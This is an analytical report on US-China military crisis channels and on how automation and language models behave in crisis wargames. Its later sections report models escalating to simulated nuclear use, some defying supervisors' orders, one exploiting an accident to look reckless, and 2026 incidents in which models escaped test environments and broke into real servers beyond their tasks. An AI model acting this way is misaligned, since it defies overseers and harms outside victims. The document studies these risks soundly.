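The maritime safety talks date from January 1998, when the US Department of Defense and China's defense ministry signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998). An admiral or general leads each delegation to a yearly meeting of two or three days, and both sides have to agree on the agenda. The delegations can discuss how to avoid accidents or how ships should communicate when they meet, and working groups can study these questions in more detail. The agreement allows special meetings about a particular concern only if both sides want one, and it provides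 no emergency line.

The two ministries signed two more documents in November 2014. The National Interest's *MOUs* traces them partly to a dangerous encounter that year between a Chinese fighter and an American P-8 patrol plane, which made Washington eager for results before a summit.

The *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014) covers less than its title suggests. One of its two original annexes deals with briefings on documents such as defense white papers, and the other with invitations to watch exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Neither requires a warning before a missile test. Both sides take part voluntarily, and either can leave by giving written notice.

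The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) is for crews who meet at sea and in the air. It builds on the international collision regulations of 1972 and on a code that Pacific navies adopted for unplanned encounters. Under a later annex, aircrews should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid rude gestures, according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*. Crews can follow these rules in seconds, without waiting for a minister. But the memorandum is nonbinding, and its advice to aircrews is little help with uncrewed drones.

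Senior commanders in the region can also talk to each other. In September 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led American forces in the Pacific, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. Neither government appears to have published rules for such calls, including any that oblige a commander to take one. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China has agreed to a standing link between the Southern Theater Command and Vietnam's navy.

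### The American case for talking when relations are worst

American officials argue that contact is most valuable when relations are bad, because that is when each side is most likely to assume the worst. Friendly navies would treat a collision between their ships as an accident, but if an American and a Chinese ship collide during a blockade of Taiwan, each government may think the other has started a war. A ten-minute call could correct the mistake. A government that suspends contact to punish its rival also loses its own best way of asking what happened.

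Most of the evidence comes from the Cold War. Freeman and McFarland write that Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used it dozens of times. In 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises". The hotline's own contribution is hard to judge, because both governments badly wanted to avoid a nuclear war and might have found another way to talk.

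Freeman and McFarland also cite the Korean War. In 1950, China warned through intermediaries that it would intervene if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Washington didn't ask Beijing how seriously to take the warnings, and the two armies were fighting within weeks of the crossing. The case supports the American argument for direct contact, although China sent the message and the United States failed to follow it up.

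Even very hostile governments can keep talking. By some counts, President Dwight Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear attack eight times, yet his administration agreed to regular talks with Beijing. The two governments didn't recognize each other, and their meetings may have been little more than shouting matches, but neither side broke them off for good, and they quietly continued until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971.

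### The Chinese case against safer encounters

Chinese officials focus first on the American operations that bring the two forces together. American planes and ships regularly collect intelligence near China's coast, while Chinese forces do not routinely do the same off California. After a round of the maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the PLA agreed that communication helps troops "avoid misperception and miscalculation", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. In the same statement, the PLA opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment" of China and rejected actions that undermine Chinese sovereignty "under the pretext of freedom of navigation and overflight".

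From this position, rules for close encounters are seriously flawed because they treat the encounters as legitimate. Freeman and McFarland sum up the objection as "seatbelts for speeders". Drivers who feel safer may drive faster, and American commanders may likewise send more planes if they expect a phone call to resolve every incident.

Suppose the United States flies 100 surveillance missions a month near China, and new rules halve the risk of a collision on each one. Washington feels safer and flies 150. The total risk of a collision has fallen by a quarter, which American officials would call a success. But China objects to the missions even when nobody collides, and there are now 50 more of them a month. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether the rules had helped, even if they agreed on every number.

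The argument is weaker because American flights do not clearly depend on such rules. The United States resumed its flights near China in 2001, within weeks of the EP-3 crew's release and 13 years before the two sides adopted the rules for encounters. Fear of another collision may still have discouraged some missions, but there is little public evidence that it did.

The 1998 agreement covers forces "operating in accordance with international law", but the two governments still disagree about whether that includes American forces conducting surveillance off China's coast.

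Some Chinese scholars add that the Cold War is a poor model. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and can't safely be as open. Both Moscow and Washington also feared a surprise attack, so they had similar reasons to reassure each other.

Beijing also wants trust to come before procedure. It considers the instability political at root, and blames above all what it regards as Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests". When the PLA has suspended contacts, it has blamed American "obstacles". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* lists these as arms sales to Taiwan, air and naval reconnaissance, and the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2000, which limits what American officers may show the PLA. To a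 Chinese official, Washington seems to be asking for a better hotline to manage the consequences of selling weapons to Taiwan, a policy it has no intention of changing.

Waiting for trust before setting up crisis communication is risky because trust may take decades to build and a collision could happen at any time. China has a reasonable complaint about US ships sailing near its coast, but a stray missile would be just as dangerous whichever government was right about that.

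### American complaints about secrecy

American officials and analysts object that China hides what they would need to know to trust it. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Stokes (2024) said that Chinese uses of military AI are "still shrouded in secrecy". Bresnick (2024) reported in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study, that the PLA had not released official guidance on how it would fight with AI. Chinese officers can at least read the US directive on autonomous weapons, which is public, but American officers have no comparable Chinese text.

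China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and protects them partly by hiding them, so secrecy has a military purpose. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, quoted by Freeman and McFarland, says Beijing puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and keeps a high level of secrecy. American openness also has limits, such as the Pentagon's silence about its weapon reviews.

The two complaints reinforce each other. American planes fly near China partly to learn what China doesn't publish, and the flights give the PLA another reason to hide things. Either government would take a risk by making the first concession, since China might expose its forces and the United States might lose sight of preparations for an attack on Taiwan.

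### Two explanations for unanswered calls

Freeman and McFarland give two explanations for China's silence in crises. According to the strategic explanation, Beijing refuses calls on purpose. Silence shows anger and leaves Washington unsure what China will do next, which may make it act more cautiously. Chinese strategists have described crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power. The PLA's idea of "effective control" means shaping a crisis to China's advantage, sometimes by escalating it. A call that quickly calmed both sides could end the crisis before China gained that advantage.

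The organizational explanation is that Chinese officials don't have permission to speak early in a crisis. Orders and information flow mostly downward in the Chinese system, and a lower official who talks to a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence. Officials therefore wait until the top leaders have consulted the relevant parts of the party and state, which can take days. During that time, a Chinese general might not answer a call even if he wants to explain an accident.

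Both explanations predict silence just after a surprise. They differ when China's leaders have had time to decide. If the problem is mainly organizational, officials should then be able to talk, even to an angry rival. If silence is strategic, they should answer when China wants reassurance and refuse when it wants to show displeasure. The best-known cases look like this:

| Event | Time to decide beforehand | What happened |
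|---|---|---|
| American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | None | Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | None | The American ambassador waited about 12 hours for the foreign ministry |
| Seizure of an underwater drone, 2016 | Unclear | The Chinese ship acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
| Chinese fear of an American attack, 2020 | Probably weeks | General Milley got through and reassured his counterpart |
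| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Weeks | Austin and Milley couldn't reach their counterparts |
| Balloon shootdown, 2023 | Days | China's defense minister declined Austin's call |

The cases from 1999 and 2001 fit either explanation. Darryl Johnson's story that China's leaders were away planting trees in 2001 makes an organizational delay quite plausible. The 2016 seizure is also ambiguous, because the crew may have lacked permission to discuss the drone or may have had orders not to.

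In the last three cases, the organizational explanation alone can't account for why Beijing took the Pentagon's call in 2020 but not in 2022 or 2023. In 2022, Chinese leaders knew in advance that Pelosi might come, and they had a detailed military response ready. By the time Austin tried to call about the balloon in 2023, China's foreign ministry had already published an explanation. In both cases the leadership had decided what to say but didn't want to say it to the Pentagon. Beijing took the call in 2020, when it worried that Donald Trump might start a conflict before the election.

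Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the 2020 call had help from Track II dialogue (talks between experts and former officials who don't speak for their governments). Participants had told the Pentagon about China's worries, so Milley knew what reassurance to offer. Refused calls may also be better known than answered ones, since Washington has reason to publicize a refusal and both sides may keep a successful call quiet.

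China's dealings with its neighbors also suggest that its silence is strategic. Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing has repeatedly avoided using its hotline with the Philippines, with which it has a bitter territorial dispute, while agreeing to the naval link with Vietnam. But agreeing to a link doesn't show that Beijing would answer calls on it. A better test would be a sudden accident with a friendly country, when China had no reason to show anger. If Beijing still stayed silent for a day, its decision-making would be the likely cause.

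A text-based hotline, which the risk researcher Christian Ruhl has proposed, could provide another test of whether Beijing's silence is deliberate or the result of a slow system. A duty officer could acknowledge a message without committing the government to anything. If Chinese officers acknowledged messages within minutes in every dispute but real answers took two days, that would suggest a slow system. If the acknowledgments also stopped whenever Beijing was angry, the silence would look deliberate. The two ministries may already hold some of the evidence, because the crisis annex asks them to review the circumstances of all proposed calls each year. Neither can share the content of notifications with third parties without the other's consent.

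For now, both explanations are probably true, but at different times. Slow decision-making probably explains much of Beijing's silence in the first hours after a surprise, and strategy explains much of the silence that continues after its leaders have made up their minds. Since 2022 and 2023, American officials have learned to treat an unanswered call as a deliberate signal, so they could misread the early silence. If a Chinese drone malfunctioned and sank an American ship, Beijing might be silent that afternoon because its leaders were still finding out what had happened.

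### How Chinese officials and scholars think about military AI

China's official position on military AI rests on much the same reasoning as its position on hotlines. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asks countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It presents this restraint as a way to prevent miscalculation, loss of trust and escalation. The paper names no country, but its request would restrict the United States most because it is the leading military power.

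The paper also says that weapons must remain under human control, that people should be able to suspend them at any time, and that countries should avoid using immature technology. It calls for policy dialogue and a universal international regime, but doesn't mention hotlines or notifying rivals of accidents. China returned to the subject the following year at arms talks in Geneva with its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022).

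American readers have some reason for doubt, because Chinese officers hope AI will help them catch up with or pass the United States. Bresnick quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, who called AI-based warfare a "rare opportunity" to do so. Retired Chinese officers have been just as skeptical of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. Each side suspects the other urges restraint to slow its rival down.

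Chinese specialists write about the dangers more bluntly than the foreign ministry does. For his CSET study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. Many writers worried that AI was too hard to explain, predict or control. They thought it could start or widen a war, or attack civilians and friendly troops. Some pointed out that no one could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Many also believed the PLA was behind the American military, while many Americans feared the opposite.

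In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) found that almost every article he reviewed on escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Writers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected AI to increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises. Others feared that a rushed system might malfunction, that fighting in cyberspace could spread, or that software could make nuclear command systems less reliable and so cause an accidental nuclear war.

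These fears clash with older Chinese writing on crises. According to Bresnick, official PLA guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation could serve political goals. Chinese strategists have generally been confident of controlling a conventional war, though less so a nuclear one. A government that wants to raise and lower pressure in a crisis, or to stay silent deliberately, needs its forces to wait for its decisions. Beijing loses little by leaving a call unanswered for two days if both fleets stay where they are, but if automated defenses are reacting to each other in that time, the crisis may escalate without any decision by Chinese leaders.

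It is unclear how widely Chinese commanders share these worries. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so the sample can't show what share of Chinese experts is worried. Their writers may not know about secret programs, and censorship may have removed some views. The articles are also at least four years old, which is a long time in AI. In 2024, Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its official approach to crises.

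AI may also do little to speed up the Chinese decisions that matter most. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making could limit its use of decision-support systems. A Chinese commander might learn from software within seconds that a drone has fired by mistake, but he would still need permission to tell the Americans.

Chinese criticism of the United States in 2026 has concerned both military and civilian AI. In September, 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou Li, on AI and world order), cited foreign reports that American forces had used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Zhou also wrote that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic, a leading American AI company, a "supply chain risk", and argued that this exposed a deep conflict within the US government over who controls AI. In July, after OpenAI models escaped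 a test environment and broke into another company's servers, 钟言 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control), blamed a market-led American approach that pays too little attention to safety. The incident involved no weapons, but it gave Chinese writers a concrete example of American AI exceeding its limits.

The strongest warning came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide) that AI-assisted command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgment could very easily cause a conflict to escalate quickly. Qing Yuan adds that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control. A Party journal carries more political weight than the specialist articles Bresnick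 studied, though the essay isn't PLA guidance.

According to the essay, export controls and exclusive clubs created by "certain countries" have damaged trust between the major powers and stalled cooperation on controlling military AI. It recommends rebuilding trust by starting with practical projects on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. It also favors a long-term dialogue on limits for autonomous weapons.

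Beijing and Washington therefore describe the danger from military AI in similar terms but disagree about what to do first. An American official who took the *Qiushi* essay's warning seriously would want the two militaries to discuss their software now, because distrust makes a misjudgment more dangerous. The essay gives the same distrust as a reason to start with weather instead.

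## How automated systems and language models behave in crises

Armed forces have used automated warning and air-defense systems for decades, and a few well-documented emergencies show how crews respond to these systems. Military staffs began using language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only recently. Nearly everything researchers know about how these models behave in a crisis comes from wargames and questionnaires.

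### Emergencies in 1983, 1988 and 2003

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and soon afterward four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a command center near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Relations with Washington were terrible, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. But Petrov knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed no missiles. He reported a false alarm. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

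*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that people who want a "human in the loop", a person who must approve any use of force, presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov later said that his colleagues were career soldiers trained to follow orders, and he thought they would have passed the alarm on. With a different officer on duty, Soviet leaders might have been told that an attack was under way.

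On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain, William Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them.

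American military investigators found several small failures behind the error. One sailor's equipment had probably picked up the code of a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so officers relied on colleagues to call out changing numbers from small displays. The crew repeatedly radioed warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots couldn't hear. About seven minutes after takeoff, the crew fired two missiles with Rogers's approval, killing all 290 people on the plane. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread good data. The captain of a nearby American frigate had watched the same plane and concluded it was no threat.

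The shootdown did not lead to a wider war. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later and later took the United States to the International Court of Justice. But many Iranians never believed that a ship with such advanced equipment could have made the mistake, and better software would make such a mistake even harder to believe.

In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews trusted their software when it was wrong. The Patriot air-defense system can track, classify and shoot down aircraft and missiles with little human help. On March 23, a Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The jet's friend-or-foe signal wasn't working, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both men aboard.

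On April 2, Patriot software misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer told the crew to ready the launchers but had not decided to shoot. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot. If this account is right, the F/A-18 shootdown was a true accident, whereas the Tornado was shot down because of a mistaken human decision.

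Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the two jets, but the Vincennes crew needed to trust theirs more. The three cases also can't show how often crews get such decisions right, because emergencies that people handle well rarely become famous. Patriot crews, for example, shot down several real Iraqi missiles in the same war.

### Who trusts a machine too much

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias in a survey experiment, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, and asked them to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Participants then received a suggestion that the survey attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

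People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to reject its suggestions, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence in themselves and how the survey described the adviser's competence.

If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them trust it more than they should. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone. Its participants were also ordinary adults with no lives at stake. An air-defense officer has practiced the task and knows that a mistake could kill someone. That might make him more careful, or it might make him more likely to accept whatever the screen shows when a missile appears to be coming toward him.

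### Wargames in which people command the machines

In 2020, the research organization RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, based on a wargame set in a future Asia where the United States, China and their neighbors had many autonomous systems. The players showed resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had to act, much as a government might put its bombers on alert. The speed of the machines then led to escalation the players had not wanted. RAND's researchers also worried that machines would be bad at recognizing when an opponent was trying to de-escalate.

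This was one game, and its designers decided how fast and how capable the machines were. Its most useful result is the players' use of autonomy to signal determination, because that was a human choice. A government that switches its weapons to automatic for this purpose in a crisis also makes an accident more likely when it would be most dangerous.

Stanford University's Hoover Institution has run a game about the same kind of choice in a crisis over Taiwan. Players from government, the military, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). In the players' briefing (Hoover Institution, 2023), new weapons for Taiwan require up to 1,000 American military advisers on the island, and China responds with large exercises in June 2026.

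The journalist Joshua Keating was on the Chinese side in a Hoover game in late 2025, which he describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). His team played the vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, who advise Xi Jinping. A naval commander asked permission to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the area. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. If such a system wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless vessels as threats, it would flag ten boats in a harmless fleet of 200.

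Keating's team turned the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several of the crew. American politicians demanded retaliation, and the two countries came close to war. All the groups of players had kept a person in the loop and continued to do so as the crisis got worse.

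The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how likely such a failure is or whether human approval would prevent it. The players' choices are better evidence. They didn't want to hand over control even when the organizers assured them the system was reliable, which fits Horowitz's view that leaders like to keep their options open. But they still switched on an untested system during a crisis.

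### The first language models in the players' seats

Researchers began to replace the human players with language models after ChatGPT made them popular. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early version of GPT-4 without its final training. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences each day. Some games began peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times.

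All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. The countries tended to build up their arms, and a few launched nuclear weapons. The early version of GPT-4 was the most aggressive. It had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the ones they prefer. An armed force would be unlikely to give its staff such a model, so the average for the other four is more relevant than the most alarming results. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones.

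Rivera's games had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with GPT models in a two-move game from the same Hoover program. In the game, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The experts and the models both played senior officials advising the president on when the ships could fire.

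The models agreed with the experts on many broad points but could be more aggressive, and their answers changed considerably when the scenario did. When Lamparth and colleagues had a model write out the advisers' discussion, the simulated advisers agreed far too easily, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference to their decisions. A commander who used such a model to rehearse an argument among Chinese leaders would probably hear too little disagreement.

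By contrast, the National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024) describes an early game about a Taiwan crisis, played at George Mason University, in which the human players were consistently more aggressive than the AI. China backed down against the humans but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI. One game could easily have turned out differently, but this one suggests that a cautious adviser doesn't always keep the peace, and that a low escalation score is good only if the other side isn't waiting for a sign of weakness.

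The models tested in Rivera's and Lamparth's studies are now outdated, but the studies' methods remain influential. Later researchers have mostly argued about what caused the escalation.

### Asking a model to calm down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera's peaceful scenario to see whether simple instructions would make a model less aggressive. They chose a small model, Mistral 7B, because its developers had given it little safety training. They ran ten games for each version of the instructions and scored each country's escalation based on its actions.

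In one version, the model had to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. The average score fell 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. There were no nuclear actions, compared with an average of 0.08 per country in the baseline games, or about six in all across ten games with eight countries. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by only 8 percent.

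Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average score by 48 percent. The model then chose its most likely answers more consistently and made fewer wild moves.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature, but one small model is weak support for that conclusion. Their game didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved any of their goals, and no opponent tried to exploit those countries. If 50 words of instructions can make a model more peaceful, equally short instructions could make it more aggressive, perhaps without the officer who wrote them realizing it. The study is strong evidence that the instructions matter, so armed forces should test a model with the instructions they plan to use.

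### Three newer models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer game with more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they planned to do, and could bluff.

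In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The games also included accidental escalation. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action in both of those cases, while Gemini chose the third attack deliberately.

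The models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use that reputation to keep the territory it had gained.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios. Still, the difference is large enough to raise concern that tests without time pressure may not predict how a model will behave in a crisis.

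### American and Chinese models compared

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warned that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, had a worrying tendency to escalate. In the nuclear scenarios it describes, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time. But an earlier test of conventional crises had found little difference between the two countries' models. The Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time, about as often as two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

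A fuller study from CSIS and the company Scale AI in August gives even less support to a national divide. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and the wording and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

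Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either a threat or an attack ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the differences to where the developers are based.

The models also often changed their answers when the researchers repeated the same question:

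| Model | Developer's country | Same answer all five times | Nuclear in some runs, not in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | China | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |

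On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. If a model has a 20 percent chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a certain crisis, an officer who asks once will probably not see that advice. If five officers ask separately, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them will. Although Gemini was the most consistent model, it recommended nuclear use more often than the others did, if still rarely.

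The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The average share of nuclear threats and attacks was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An American planner who asked a model to predict Beijing's next move might therefore get an answer that depends on how credible the model treats that promise as being. American strategists disagree about the promise's credibility, and the planner might not notice that the answer assumes one side of that debate.

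Because Jensen and colleagues did not give the same questions to human experts, their results can show that models differ from one another and answer inconsistently, but not whether models are more aggressive or less consistent than the people who now do this work.

### Is it the model or the game?

Payne thinks the escalation in his games came from the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, put more weight on the models' training data, because strategists have written far more about threats and nuclear war than about how to back down. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the rules of the games caused it.

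*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, both sides still avoided war. Then they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

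They ran each version only a few times, and they admit they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differed from Payne's. But Payne's rules support their suspicion. In his games, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A model could learn from a few turns that restraint was a losing strategy. The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns under the same rules and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling.

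A simpler experiment also found large differences between models. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100 in 640 short scenarios, repeating each one 100 times. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by about 23, while heavy civilian deaths lowered it by much less. The average scores of other models ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap is larger than the effect of any single fact about the war, so an armed force's choice of model could affect the advice it gets more than a new piece of intelligence would.

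Running a wargame thousands of times doesn't average out a model's biases, because every copy of the model has the same ones. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one model, changing only the goals and the way players choose their moves. They also want to know when models are reasoning and when they are repeating history. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

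### Playing president and advising a staff

In both Rivera's and Payne's games, models acted as national leaders and nobody could overrule them. No government is known to have given a language model that power. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand over a nuclear launch decision, and that the danger lies in how AI affects the people who make it. On this view, Payne's 95 percent is weak evidence about the chance of nuclear war, though it could still indicate what a model would suggest to a tired officer who consulted it.

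The players also faced no real consequences. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human wargamers don't face real bombs either, and League and Dawson note that games push people toward action. It is therefore fairer to compare models with human players than with real presidents. Neither comparison can show what a president facing real missiles would do with a model's advice.

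Multiple-choice tests like the one from CSIS are closer to staff work, since military planners normally give a commander several courses of action to compare. But they leave out much of what a good adviser would suggest, such as consulting an ally, sending a private message or waiting for more information. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 19 percent of their answers about escalation and 39 percent of their other answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or added conditions to them.

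A model's list of options could mislead a commander. For example, a model might draft three responses to a Chinese blockade: warning shots, an attack on one ship and an attack on a naval base. A commander who picks the warning shots may believe he has chosen the mild option, even though the list left out calling Beijing first. A good staff might catch the omission if it had time. None of these studies measured how often officers change their minds after reading a model's advice, which is the result that would matter most.

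In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) worries that wargames could carry AI models' mistakes into policy. A model can play the enemy, decide what happens next and summarize the lessons, so its mistakes may look like findings about the world. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military plans unless its users can show, with evidence others can check, that it is safe to rely on. Until then, he would use these games only to test the models.

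Newer models with better reasoning have not solved the problem so far. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes even against their supervisor's orders. But the newest models named in any of these studies came out in late 2025 or early 2026, and the leading companies have since released considerably stronger ones that none of the studies tested. These stronger models may be more careful or better at persuading people, and an armed force can't determine which from older models' escalation scores.

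### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The closest events to an attack that nobody ordered happened in 2026, when AI models broke into real computer systems outside the cybersecurity tests they were undergoing. Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed such cases. In the cases Anthropic disclosed, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

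Unlike the wargames, these tests had real victims. The models attacked because the testers had given them hacking tasks, but they went beyond what anyone had intended. A military system might do the same if someone set its limits incorrectly.

The same mistake could look deliberate if it crossed a border. Suppose an American defense contractor tests a model on a copy of a Chinese port's network, and a wrong setting lets the model reach the network of the real port, which also supplies the Chinese navy. Chinese engineers detect the intrusion and trace it to a Pentagon contractor. They can't see the model's instructions or tell whether the intrusion was meant for spying or sabotage. American officials might not learn about the test for days, and Beijing might not believe their explanation because it has heard Washington deny hacking many times before.

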